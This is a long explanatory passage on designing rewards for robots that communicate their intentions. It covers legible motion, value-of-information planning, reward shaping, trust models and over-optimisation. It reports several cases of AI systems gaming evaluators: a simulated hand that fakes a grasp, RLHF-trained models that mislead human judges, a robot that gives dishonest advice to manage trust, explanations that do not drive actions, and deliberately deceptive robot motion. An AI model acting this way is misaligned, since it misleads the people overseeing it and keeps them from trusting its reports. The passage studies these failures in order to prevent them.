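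The clause doesn't specify a comprehension test, a pass mark or who has to understand the machine. The same annex is far more exact about noise. Manufacturers have to state the sound pressure at a workstation if it exceeds 70 decibels, describe how they measured it and give the uncertainty of the result. A comparable rule for robots might require that a certain share of untrained operators correctly predict the machine's next action a second before it happens. Until a technical standard includes such a rule, a manufacturer could try to justify its design with a legibility score, a questionnaire or a test of real operators, and these may give different results.

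Other clauses of the regulation limit how a manufacturer could make a robot comprehensible. Information for operators must be easy to understand and must not overload them, so a manufacturer cannot meet the requirement by displaying everything the robot computes. A machine also may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it may not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. These limits would apply to a robot arm that learned from a co-worker's reactions to swing wider and wider on its way to the bottle.

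## Weighing communication against the task

A clear reach often takes longer than a direct one, and a spoken message interrupts whoever hears it. To decide how far a robot should go to make itself understood, a designer has to put clarity, task performance and interruptions on the same scale. The simplest way is to add them up:

R = R_task + λ × R_comm − κ × C

R_task is the task reward. R_comm is the communication reward, such as a legibility score or a number of bits, and C is the cost of communicating, such as the number of messages. The weight λ sets how much task reward the robot will give up for one point of communication reward. In the cup-and-bottle example, the reach through (1,2) is 0.11 units longer than the straight one and scores 0.029 more for legibility. If each unit of length reduces the task reward by one point, the arm takes the longer path only if λ is above about 4.

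The weight κ sets the penalty for each interruption, like the ten points that Chen and colleagues' planner subtracts for each picture. A large λ adds little once people understand the robot. For example, when Liu and colleagues doubled their legibility weight, comprehension barely rose.

### Paying for clarity or only for the result

Most of the systems described so far use a bonus design, in which communication earns a reward of its own. An outcome-only design sets λ to zero and rewards the robot for what it and the person achieve together, minus the cost of communicating. The robot then communicates only if a better-informed person would act better. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information:

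value of a message = E[R_task if the person hears it] − E[R_task if they don't]

Here E stands for the expected value. The robot sends the message if its value is greater than its cost.

Suppose the arm is going for the bottle and can say so at a cost of 0.2 points. In the bonus design, it also earns one point for every bit by which the message raises the observer's log score. Whether it should speak depends on what the person is doing:

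- One person is wiping the far end of the table. They have no idea which object the arm will fetch, but they will carry on wiping either way.
- Another is about to pick up one of the two objects and doesn't mind which. If they choose the bottle, the arm has to stop and the pair loses four points. Without the message this happens half the time, so the message is worth two points.
- A third wants the cup and is already 90% sure that the arm is going for the bottle. A collision would cost 20 points, so reaching now has an expected cost of two. Waiting until the arm's goal is obvious costs one, so they wait. The message would let them reach immediately.

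| Person | Gain in log score | Value to the task | Net reward with bonus | Net reward, outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping the table | 1 bit | 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Picking up either object | 1 bit | 2 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Waiting for the cup | 0.15 bits | 1 | +0.95 | +0.8 |

Only the bonus design makes the arm speak to the person wiping the table, who learns a full bit but doesn't use it. The bonus design does even worse if its task reward covers only the robot's own movement, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's planner. The net rewards are then +0.8, +0.8 and −0.05, so the arm speaks to the person who has no use for the message but not to the one waiting for it.

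The outcome-only design needs a better model of people, because the robot has to predict what they will do with a belief as well as what they will believe. Dragan describes this difficulty for a self-driving car that tries to learn how attentive another driver is. A planner that treated the driver's style as a hidden part of the world would find the right balance between learning and driving without a separate reward for learning, but the computation is intractable for continuous movement. The researchers therefore added such a reward, equal to λ times the expected fall in the entropy of the car's own belief. The car learned to nudge towards the other driver's lane, because an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would not.

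Other systems approximate the value of information with simpler rules. In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022), the robot compares what it knows with what it thinks the person knows, and speaks only if the difference could endanger the plan. *GOMA* (2024) plans messages and physical actions together and directs the messages at beliefs that matter for the goal.

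An outcome-only robot also ignores anything its task reward leaves out, such as whether the person wiping the table might feel safer knowing where the arm is going. It has no reason to correct a person's false belief if that belief happens to help the task.

### Choosing when to speak

In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) built a planner called CommPlan that comes close to the outcome-only design. It combines the task reward with a penalty for communicating and gives no reward for what the person learns.

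In the test task, a person makes four sandwiches while a robot arm pours four cups of juice. The two cannot work at the same spot at the same time. The robot can announce its next action, ask where the person is going, or ask them to make the next sandwich at a particular station. The team loses reward for collisions and for every step until the meals are ready.

The cost of a message depends on t, the number of seconds since the last one:

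cost = 15^(1 − t/3)

A message sent immediately after another carries a penalty of 15 points. The penalty falls to about 3.9 after a second and a half and to 1 after three seconds, where it stays. For announcements, an extra term rewards the robot for doing what it said it would do and penalises it for doing something else.

CommPlan treats the person's next destination as a hidden state and keeps a probability for each possible destination. It learned how people move between the stations from recordings of three people working without messages. Unhelkar and colleagues specified by hand how likely people were to comply with a request or answer a question, which saved them from collecting data with a robot that did not yet have a communication strategy. Every 0.3 seconds, the planner chooses between moving and speaking by weighing their effects on the rest of the task.

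In one recorded run, the robot expected a conflict and began by asking the person to use the second station. It did not repeat the request once the person was on their way. Later it stayed silent because it was already fairly sure where they were going.

Fifteen people worked with a robot that used CommPlan, a silent robot, and a robot that followed handwritten rules. Under those rules, the robot announced each new activity, asked when it was unsure where the person was going, and made a request when it expected a conflict and the person was at the pantry. It also had to wait three seconds between messages.

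| | Team reward | Time (seconds) | Robot messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Handwritten rules | −312 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned a significantly higher reward than either the silent robot or the robot with handwritten rules. The differences in time and in people's ratings were not significant. The robot with handwritten rules sent only one message fewer than CommPlan on average but did no better than the silent robot, so the number of messages cannot explain the result.

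However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of messages. CommPlan planned its movements and messages together, whereas the robot with handwritten rules planned its movements as if it could not speak. It might ask the person to use one station and then fail to take advantage of their answer. A fairer comparison would have paired the same handwritten messages with a movement planner that took them into account.

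CommPlan also sometimes repeated itself. Unhelkar and colleagues suggest adjusting the cost to prevent this, but they found that setting costs became harder as they gave the robot more things to say.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

A robot that learns by trial and error may take a long time to discover that clear behaviour helps, because the benefit arrives only at the end of the task. Engineers can speed up learning by adding rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which rewards can be added without changing which behaviour is optimal.

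Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for driving towards its goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. According to lecture slides on their paper by Klassen (2016), the program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A robot arm that wavers between the cup and the bottle to collect reward for divergence is exploiting the same kind of flaw.

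The safe form of the bonus uses a potential, which is a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to every state s. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and the other way round. They also proved that any added reward of a different form can change the best policy in some problem, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

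The reason is that the bonus telescopes, like a reward for changes in the log score. Over N steps, its discounted total is

γᴺ × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The starting potential is the same whatever the robot does. The final potential is harmless if the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, because discounting shrinks it to zero.

Most robot tasks end, though, and then the final potential matters. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With the bonus, the unrewarded ending is the better choice for any γ above about 0.1. Grześ showed that the designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if the program cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps.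 Setting only the last bonus to zero is not enough, because the same problem can then arise one step earlier.

To apply this to communication, a designer can treat the observer's modelled belief as part of the state and use the log score as the potential. Suppose the observer starts at 50%, and the potential becomes zero when the arm picks up the bottle. With γ = 1, the bonus works out as follows:

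| Belief in the bottle just before the end | Bonus during the reach | Bonus at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.85 | +0.15 | +1 |
| 50% | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 10% | −2.32 | +3.32 | +1 |

Clear, ambiguous and misleading reaches all earn one bit in total. The change in log score described earlier had no final adjustment, so it rewarded the robot for leaving the observer convinced and could change the best policy. With the adjustment, the bonus cannot make the robot communicate more than the task warrants.

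The bonus still helps during learning because the clear reach earns most of its reward early. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a robot learning with this bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values include the potentials. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess about which states are promising, and experience gradually overrides it. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each state. For a communicating robot, that would be how much an informed partner improves the rest of the task, which isn't necessarily proportional to the number of bits.

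Engineers can sometimes convert an existing bonus into a potential-based one. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) did this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* for bonuses that encourage a program to explore. In two simulated grid environments, the conversion kept the program from settling on an inferior policy.

A potential-based bonus is a good choice if the task reward already includes everything that matters about the person. It does not help a passer-by whose understanding has no effect on the task. To make a robot slow down for that person, the designer has to change the best policy, either by adding the passer-by's interests to the task reward or by accepting some loss on the task.

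### Putting trust into the reward

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, accept such a loss but limit its size. Their bonus has the potential-based form, with a potential that depends on the person's estimated trust. They don't set it to zero at the end, so the robot benefits from finishing with more trust. They proved that

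task loss ≤ γᴺ × (E[Φ at the end with the bonus] − E[Φ at the end without it])

where both expectations assume that the robot follows its best policy. For example, if γ is 0.9, the mission lasts ten rounds and the final potentials can differ by at most 100, the bonus costs the task no more than 35 points. The designer picks a maximum loss, ε, and scales the potential to fit.

Trust in this model comes entirely from experience. The program keeps one running total for the robot's successes and another for its failures, and uses them as the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its average is

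expected trust = successes / (successes + failures)

Each success or failure can add a different amount. If the totals are 4 and 2, expected trust is 0.67. A success that adds 1 would raise it to 0.71, and a failure that adds 2 would lower it to 0.50. Unequal amounts let the model reflect the finding that people react more strongly to failures than to successes.

Guo and colleagues define two potentials: one rewards the robot when expected trust rises, and the other when expected trust moves towards a target, which could be the robot's actual reliability. They simulated only the first.

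In the simulation, a robot enters a series of buildings before a person and advises them whether to put on heavy protective gear. Using the gear takes extra time, but going without it risks injury. The simulated person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise does the opposite.

Under this assumption, the robot can score better by being dishonest. If the chance of a threat is 6%, the study's figures imply an average loss of about 12 points for going in without gear and 51 for wearing it. When trust is only 0.3, honest advice to leave the gear off loses 39 points on average, because the person usually puts it on. Advice to wear it loses 24. Without the trust bonus, the robot's best policy was to give the wrong advice at the first site whenever expected trust was below about one half.

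With ε set to 30, the robot gave honest advice over a wider range of trust levels, and with ε at 300 it did so in most cases. The task loss stayed within the limit each time. But a limit of 300 is a weak guarantee, because the wrong decision about gear loses at most 49 points more than the right one at any site, and with a discount of 0.9 these losses can total at most 490. The results also depend on people doing the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends, when many would just ignore it.

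Because the bonus telescopes, the robot can't profit by destroying trust and then rebuilding it.

A more serious problem with the target version is that the robot can lower excessive trust only by failing, because in this trust model a success always raises expected trust and a failure always lowers it. If someone trusts the arm at 0.8 to lift cups but it succeeds only 60% of the time, telling them that it often drops cups would correct them much better than failing in front of them, but the model doesn't include messages. A trust target therefore makes sense only with a model in which people can also learn from what the robot communicates.

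### Questions that show what a robot has learned

Robots that learn from people have to communicate in both directions. In one common method, the robot shows a person two movements and asks which they prefer. It chooses the pair that should teach it the most, but the person may draw the wrong conclusion from the question.

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) illustrates this with a robot arm that puts away dishes. The arm already knows that it should stack them but doesn't know how high to carry them. An informative question might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The robot learns about height from the answer, but the person may conclude that it still doesn't know about stacking.

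The opposite extreme is a question that only reveals what the robot knows. Both movements would stack the dishes, with one starting low and ending high and the other doing the reverse. The person can see that the robot is unsure about height, but their average heights are the same, so the answer teaches the robot nothing. Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question Q that maximises

I(θ; q) + λ × b(z*)

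The first term, the mutual information between the person's preferences θ and their answer q, is how much the robot expects to learn from the answer. In the second term, z* is a summary of what the robot has learned so far, and b(z*) is the probability the person assigns to it. Like the log score, this term depends on the truth, provided the observer model is right.

The observer model assumes that people expect questions to resemble the robot's knowledge. For each feature, such as height, it compares the average and spread of the two movements in a question with those of what the robot would do if it had to act now. The likelihood of a question falls exponentially with the squared difference. Suppose the robot is sure that the stacking error should be 0 and expects a height of 0.5, with a spread of 0.3. A question with two stacking movements at heights of 0.2 and 0.8 matches this exactly.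 If one of the movements instead has a stacking error of 1, the squared difference is 0.5 and the question is 0.61 times as likely. The model also assumes that people remember only the last few questions.

The balance between the two terms shifts without the designer having to change λ. If people answer consistently, each answer leaves less to learn, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the robot increasingly asks questions that show what it has learned.

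Habibian and colleagues first tested the observer model online. Fifty people watched purely revealing questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the robot understood each of three preferences. They gave significantly lower ratings to the preferences the robot was unsure about. In simulations with 100 artificial users, a robot using the combined objective learned as quickly as one asking purely informative questions and revealed as much as one asking purely revealing questions. Purely informative questions revealed no more than random ones. But the artificial users interpreted the questions with the robot's own observer model, so these results are weak evidence of how well real people would understand the questions.

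Two small studies with a real robot arm provide better evidence. In one, ten people taught the arm three tasks by answering eight questions for each. They found the questions from the combined objective easier to answer and more revealing than purely informative ones, and they gave similar ratings to what the robot had learned from each type.

In the other study, ten new people taught the robot to put a cup on a shelf. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen using the combined objective, participants recognised that the robot had learned the right shelf and position but not the right cup. After purely informative questions, they were unsure about all three. This is a stronger comprehension test than Liu and colleagues' simulation, because someone who assumed the robot had understood them would have been wrong about the cup.

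The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, participants answered all twelve without letting it start. With the combined objective, they usually stopped after about six. The extra information therefore saved people about half the questions, a benefit that an outcome-only design could also measure. A robot rewarded only for finishing its training quickly would have had reason to ask similar questions, but its planner would have needed to predict when each person would stop.

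## How a robot can score well without being understood

A communication reward is useful only while a higher score means that people understand the robot better. Over-optimisation begins when the robot keeps raising its score without being better understood. The clearest example in robotics involves legible motion, and the planner's own designers found it.

### Exaggeration that confuses people

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested how much exaggeration people can make sense of. Seven videos showed a dot moving towards one of two goals. In one, the dot took the most efficient path. In the others, the planner could exaggerate the motion until the path's cost reached a limit β, which doubled from one video to the next, from 10 to 320. Each participant watched one video, slowed to 28 seconds, and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal. The score again combined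 speed with correctness. The researchers recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses.

Every exaggerated path with a limit of 20 or more scored significantly better than the efficient path. The average score peaked at a limit of 40 and, to the researchers' surprise, did not fall significantly beyond that. This may be because people watching the widest swing either guessed almost immediately or waited until the dot arrived, as the individual scores suggest. The score therefore contained little information about what they thought in between.

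In a follow-up study, 90 people watched only the first half of a path. They named the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and rated how strongly they believed that the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, which counted against people who guessed wrong, was highest with the limit at 40. With the limit at 320, people were less confident and believed significantly more strongly in "neither". (The paper prints a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.02, so this is probably a misprint.)

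In the first study, real people answered a question that had a correct answer, but their scores still didn't reveal the confusion. A robot trained on those scores would have had little incentive to choose the moderate swing over the extreme one.

### Why the modelled observer is never confused

The planner exaggerates this far because its observer model cannot find a path strange. In the running example, the arm starts equally far from the cup and the bottle, and the observer has no reason to favour either. The formula for the observer's belief then reduces to

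belief in the bottle = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_cup − r_bottle)))

where r_cup and r_bottle are the distances from the hand's present position to the two objects. The length already travelled cancels, so it does not appear here, however long the detour.

Suppose the hand swings out to (3,2), which is 2.83 units from the bottle and 4.47 from the cup. The belief in the bottle is then 0.84. The whole path to the bottle is 6.43 units long, 56% longer than the direct one. In the model, this movement is unlikely for either object, with a probability of 0.10 for the bottle and 0.02 for the cup, relative to 1 for a direct reach. But Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between them, about five to one. Since the beliefs in the two objects must add up to 1, the model cannot represent the suspicion that the arm is broken.

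Wider swings raise the belief further, towards a ceiling of 0.88. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner measures cost by squared speed instead of length, and they proved that with two goals its score never stops rising as the path bends further away from the wrong object.

This changes if the observer also considers a third possibility, that the arm is going for neither object. Suppose the observer initially assigns a probability of 0.45 to each object and 0.1 to "neither", and that any movement has a relative probability of 0.5 if the arm is going for neither.

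| Halfway point | Extra length | Belief in the bottle, two goals only | Belief in the bottle, with "neither" | Belief in "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5,2), straight | 0% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| (1,2) | 3% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| (1.5,2) | 11% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| (3,2) | 56% | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| (10,2) | 371% | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The belief in the bottle now peaks near (1.5,2) and then collapses, which resembles what happened in the follow-up study. The values 0.1 and 0.5 are only illustrative. An engineer would have to estimate the real values from people's answers, and these probably vary between robots and settings.

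### Limiting the exaggeration

Dragan and Srinivasa kept the two-goal model and restricted the planner instead. It maximises legibility subject to

cost of the path ≤ β

They call the permitted set of paths a trust region. The term comes from mathematical optimisation, where it means the region in which an approximation holds, and doesn't refer to people's trust in the robot. Once the path reaches the limit, the planner removes the part of each adjustment that would increase the path's cost. At the limit, this amounts to maximising legibility minus a penalty on cost, where β sets the size of the penalty. If the arm could make its path at most 11% longer, it could swing through (1.5,2) but not through (3,2).

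The limit works only if it comes from data on people, because where to stop can't be determined from the legibility score alone. It may also need to differ between robots. In their earlier comparison of a dot, a robot and a human, Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggeration helped less when the human was reaching. They suspect that people lose confidence as soon as another person moves a little oddly, which would call for a tighter limit. They also acknowledge that a trust region does not "fix the model itself".

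### Searching for a learned observer's mistakes

An observer model trained on people's guesses could learn that extreme detours are confusing if its training data include some. But the model will still make errors, and a robot that searches for high scores tends to find those errors.

Suppose a robot arm can choose among 1,000 paths to the bottle, each of which 70% of people would read correctly. A network estimates this share for every path, with a random error whose standard deviation is five percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 86%. With only ten paths, it would be about 78%. Searching more paths raises the highest estimate but does not make the chosen path any clearer. In practice the errors are probably systematic, and likely to be largest for unusual movements, of which the network has seen few examples. A reward for legibility pushes the robot towards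 those movements.

*Do What You Say* reports a related failure in a robot arm that used a learned critic, a network that estimates how much an action advances the task. The critic's estimates rose steadily as the arm made progress on familiar tasks, but it overestimated progress on new combinations of those tasks. When the arm chose actions by these estimates, it succeeded about 15% of the time, no better than without the critic. This critic evaluated actions rather than beliefs, but a learned observer model would have the same problem with movements unlike those in its training data.

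### Evaluators who cannot see enough

A network can also predict people's judgements perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the people are mistaken. The standard example comes from an early experiment by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human feedback, in which a person repeatedly compared two short clips of a program's behaviour and a network learned a reward function from these choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a program that was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated hand. The program learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

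*When Your AIs Deceive You* treats this as a general problem with human feedback. If a behaviour looks better to evaluators than it is, rewarding a system for their approval can encourage that behaviour. Adding evaluators would not have helped here, because everyone watching through that camera would have seen the same apparent grasp.

For several years, the main evidence that training could make a system more convincing but no more correct came from language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a story, or its solutions to programming problems. After training with a reward meant to reflect human judgement, the models were no better at the tasks, but people's false positive rate (how often they accepted wrong answers as right) rose by 24.1% for the questions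 and 18.3% for the programs.

Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that serious bugs may explain much of the result. In the story task, the network that assigned the rewards never received the story. The language model received only a short opening excerpt, which lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions, so it could learn to argue persuasively but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%.

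They repeated only one of the experimental settings and did not repeat the study with people. The missing text also does not fully explain the original result. When they removed it again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that their decision to withhold the text from the reward network was realistic because people with limited time cannot check a long text either.

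This dispute matters for robots because it concerns what the evaluator can check. A co-worker who watches the arm reach for the bottle and pick it up can correct a false impression within seconds. If the reward instead depends on the approval of someone reading a warehouse robot's account of a trip to another aisle, the robot can earn it much more easily with a plausible story, because the reader cannot quickly correct a false impression.

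### Goals that are easy to read

Legibility planners usually receive a goal and choose only how to reach it. If a robot can also choose the goal, a communication reward may affect which goal it chooses, because some goals are easier to reveal than others.

If a jug stands at (0,4), between the cup and the bottle, the most legible path to it is straight. Halfway along that path, the modelled belief that the jug is the target is only 0.36. Halfway through a reach for the bottle via (1,2), the belief that the bottle is the target is 0.47. If the robot earns 20 points per unit of belief at the halfway point, it gets 2.2 more points for choosing the bottle than for choosing the jug. It will then fetch the bottle first even if fetching the jug would be worth two points more to the people at the table.

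A household robot with a list of chores might keep wiping the table, which anyone can recognise, and put off sorting the medicine cabinet. Comprehension tests would not reveal the problem, because people would understand the robot better. It would show up only in the robot's task performance.

The legibility studies described so far could not have detected this effect because they fixed the goal in advance. Some simulated agents have come close to showing it. In the maze study by Lepers and colleagues, the agent that stayed out of sight and repeated "down" was easy to predict but achieved nothing. In the experiment by Strouse and colleagues, Alice gave up task reward to control what her behaviour revealed, although she did so to hide her goal.

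### Preparing people for the test

A robot can also raise a comprehension score by teaching people the answers to the test questions. Suppose it may face 200 kinds of situation, and its designers always test users with yes-or-no questions about the same ten. If the robot explains only those ten, its users can get every question right. They would still be guessing in the other 190, so across all 200 they would be right 52.5% of the time. Correcting for guesses lowers that to 5%, compared with 100% on the test.

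The timing of a question can have the same effect. If the reward always depended on what observers believed halfway through a reach, the arm would need to be clear only at that moment. It could move ambiguously for most of the first half, then swing sharply to the right just before the question. The follow-up study of exaggerated motion also questioned people at a fixed point. That was a sound way to test paths the planner had already produced, but it would make a poor training reward.

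The programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment used a narrow reward of this kind. According to Chandna and colleagues, the model earned reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which a program can do and still fail on harder inputs. The experiment does not show how much damage the narrow reward did, because about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off before the end.

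### Explanations that do not drive the robot

People may find a robot's sentences clear and convincing even if they have little to do with its movements. This is a particular risk with vision-language-action models, whose actions can depend directly on the camera images as well as on the reasons they write. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how closely the text and the actions match.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that plan a car's path. They kept the images the same, changed the meaning of the model's text (for example, from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left), and measured how far the planned path moved. Because any change of wording can disturb such a network, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For scale,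 they compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text had on average about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless symbols had about 16% of that effect. These models depend on having some text in that position, but its content makes little difference. A third model, Alpamayo-1.5, was more sensitive to meaning, but the largest effect was still only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

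Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text specified a movement to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5 this happened in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less often than expected by chance. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo-1.5, because its text often describes small nudges within a lane, which a bend in the road could easily outweigh.

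AutoVLA's results show that text can predict an action without causing it. One possible reason is that the model also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the turn. A passenger who read the text would usually be right about which way the car would turn but could be wrong about why. That would matter if the stated reason no longer applied and the car turned anyway.

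*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker connection. Its researchers inserted contradictory reasons into the same scene, some calling for an emergency stop, others for a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either its cameras or a record of the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5, the model that reacted most consistently to changes of meaning in Manalu and colleagues' study. The two groups inserted different kinds of text, which may explain the disagreement. In both studies, the images mattered far more than the stated reasons.

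For robot arms, *Fast ECoT* (2025) proposes a measure called action faithfulness. The researchers interrupt the model after the first i steps of its written reasoning, make it act immediately, and calculate

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

where A is the action after the full reasoning, A_i is the action after the interruption, and the bars add up the absolute differences between them. A score of zero means that the remaining steps did not change the action. A high score is harder to interpret. A model like AutoVLA, which reacts when its text disappears but hardly at all when the meaning changes, could get a high score too.

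### Rewarding consistency between words and actions

If explanations do not match actions, engineers can add a reward for making them match. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* tried this with a critic called Pinocchio. For each driving scene, the critic estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent. It checks, for example, whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the justification. The driving model's reward rises with these probabilities.

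In about 20,000 scenes the model had not seen, all five pairs were consistent in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model rewarded mainly for an accurate path. The new reward increased the average path error by about 4%. The study also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The text and the path were both appropriate responses in 7.6% of these scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

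This reward depends on a learned judge, so it can inherit the judge's mistakes. Pinocchio was least accurate on the two pairs that concern the description of the scene, and a competing reward produced better results on those pairs. Gemini, a Google model, labeled Pinocchio's training data and also judged the final results. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini, but any consistent mistake by Gemini could have counted as an improvement.

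The paper shows that all the pairs must be consistent if the text drives the action, but perfect consistency would not prove that it does. A model could choose its path from the images alone and then produce a description, a justification and a manoeuvre that all fit that path.

### What each remedy leaves open

Five remedies address different parts of the problem. Designers can limit how far the robot departs from efficient behaviour, or use the log score, which also deals with rewards that ignore whether a belief is true. They can test people who have never seen the robot, ask questions not used in training, or compare what the robot communicated with what it later did.

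| Way of scoring without being understood | Limit on deviation | Log score | Fresh observers | Unseen questions | Check against later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme exaggeration | Prevents it | Helps | Helps | Helps | No help |
| Errors in a learned observer | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | No help |
| Evaluators who see too little | No help | Helps | No help | No help | Helps |
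| Goals that are easy to read | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Answers to known questions | No help | No help | No help | Prevents it | No help |
| Explanations that don't drive actions | No help | Helps | No help | Helps | Helps |

A limit on deviation constrains only the robot's movement. It keeps that movement close to the behaviour a learned observer model was trained on, but it does not prevent the robot from making false statements, because they do not lengthen its path.

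The log score helps only if the beliefs come from people. Applied to the two-goal model, it gives the swing through (3,2) −0.25 bits and the gentler one through (1,2) −0.52, so it favours the confusing path. Adding "neither" as a third possibility changes the scores to −1.21 and −0.64, which reverses the order. Questionnaires therefore need to let people assign some probability to "neither". The correct answer must also come from outside the explanation. If the robot's own text counts as its true intention, a fluent but irrelevant text will score well.

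New observers reveal private codes and mistakes in the observer model. There have to be enough of them to capture how much people's expectations vary. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people about one robot's reach, each expected a different path. New observers also need a better view than the original evaluators had, and if they answer the same ten questions as everyone else, their answers will reveal nothing about the other 190 situations. Unseen questions solve that problem, especially if they come at unpredictable moments. They also expose some irrelevant explanations, because people who rely on a false reason will make wrong predictions when circumstances change. But if common sense is enough to predict the robot, people may answer correctly without using the explanation.

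The most direct way to test a robot's explanation is to check it against what the robot does next. *Do What You Say* builds this check into the robot. The robot's model writes a plan, generates ten possible action sequences and simulates each one. A second model compares the simulated outcomes with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. On familiar tasks, this raised the success rate to between 94% and 97%. The checker sees only the initial image and the predicted final one, so it could approve a sequence that picks up a bottle as planned but knocks over a cup on the way. It also misjudges fine contact between the gripper and objects, and it cannot help if none of the ten sequences fits the plan. Outside simulation, the robot would need an accurate model of its surroundings to predict outcomes.

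Even a reliable check of this kind would pass an arm that took an absurd detour to the bottle, as long as the arm had announced the bottle as its goal. The check would also pass a model like AutoVLA on most of its turns, even though changing the reasons in the model's text hardly affects its path.

A robot may still choose a goal because it is easy for people to read. None of the five remedies prevents this, since the robot's signals are honest and people do understand them. The simplest solution is to choose the goal using the task reward alone and apply the communication reward only to how the robot pursues it. A potential-based bonus that drops to zero at the end of the task would also work, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, including the best choice of goal.

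Fresh observers and unseen questions also work as checks only until the robot trains on them, after which designers need new ones.

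## When a robot uses people's beliefs and trust for its own ends

A robot that can predict which movements will reveal its goal can use the same model of the observer to hide it, and only its objective has to change. Strouse and colleagues' simulated agent learned to hide its goal when the weight on mutual information was negative, and a planner for legible motion needs an equally small change. A robot may also mislead people without being designed to, because false beliefs about the robot can lead people to do things that raise its reward.

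### From clear motion to deceptive motion

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied movements that conceal a robot's goal. Their planner searches for the path that minimises the observer's belief in the true goal. When there are only two goals, this maximises belief in the decoy, so the robot exaggerates its reach towards it. A longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), compares this strategy with switching between suggesting one goal and the other, and with keeping the observer's beliefs in the two goals as close together as possible.

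If the arm is going for the bottle at (1,4), it can swing left through (−1,2), where the modelled belief that it is reaching for the cup is 0.70. This path is 23% longer than the direct one, whereas the clear reach through (1,2) is only 3% longer. Moving straight up the middle to (0,3) before turning keeps the belief at exactly 0.5 and makes the path 7% longer.

In an online test, 313 people each watched part of a moving dot's path and guessed its goal. The decoy path misled people most, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching one. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were confident that the dot was heading for one of the goals, although it was moving straight up the middle. An observer model can therefore assign maximum uncertainty to a path when many people feel confident about where it leads.

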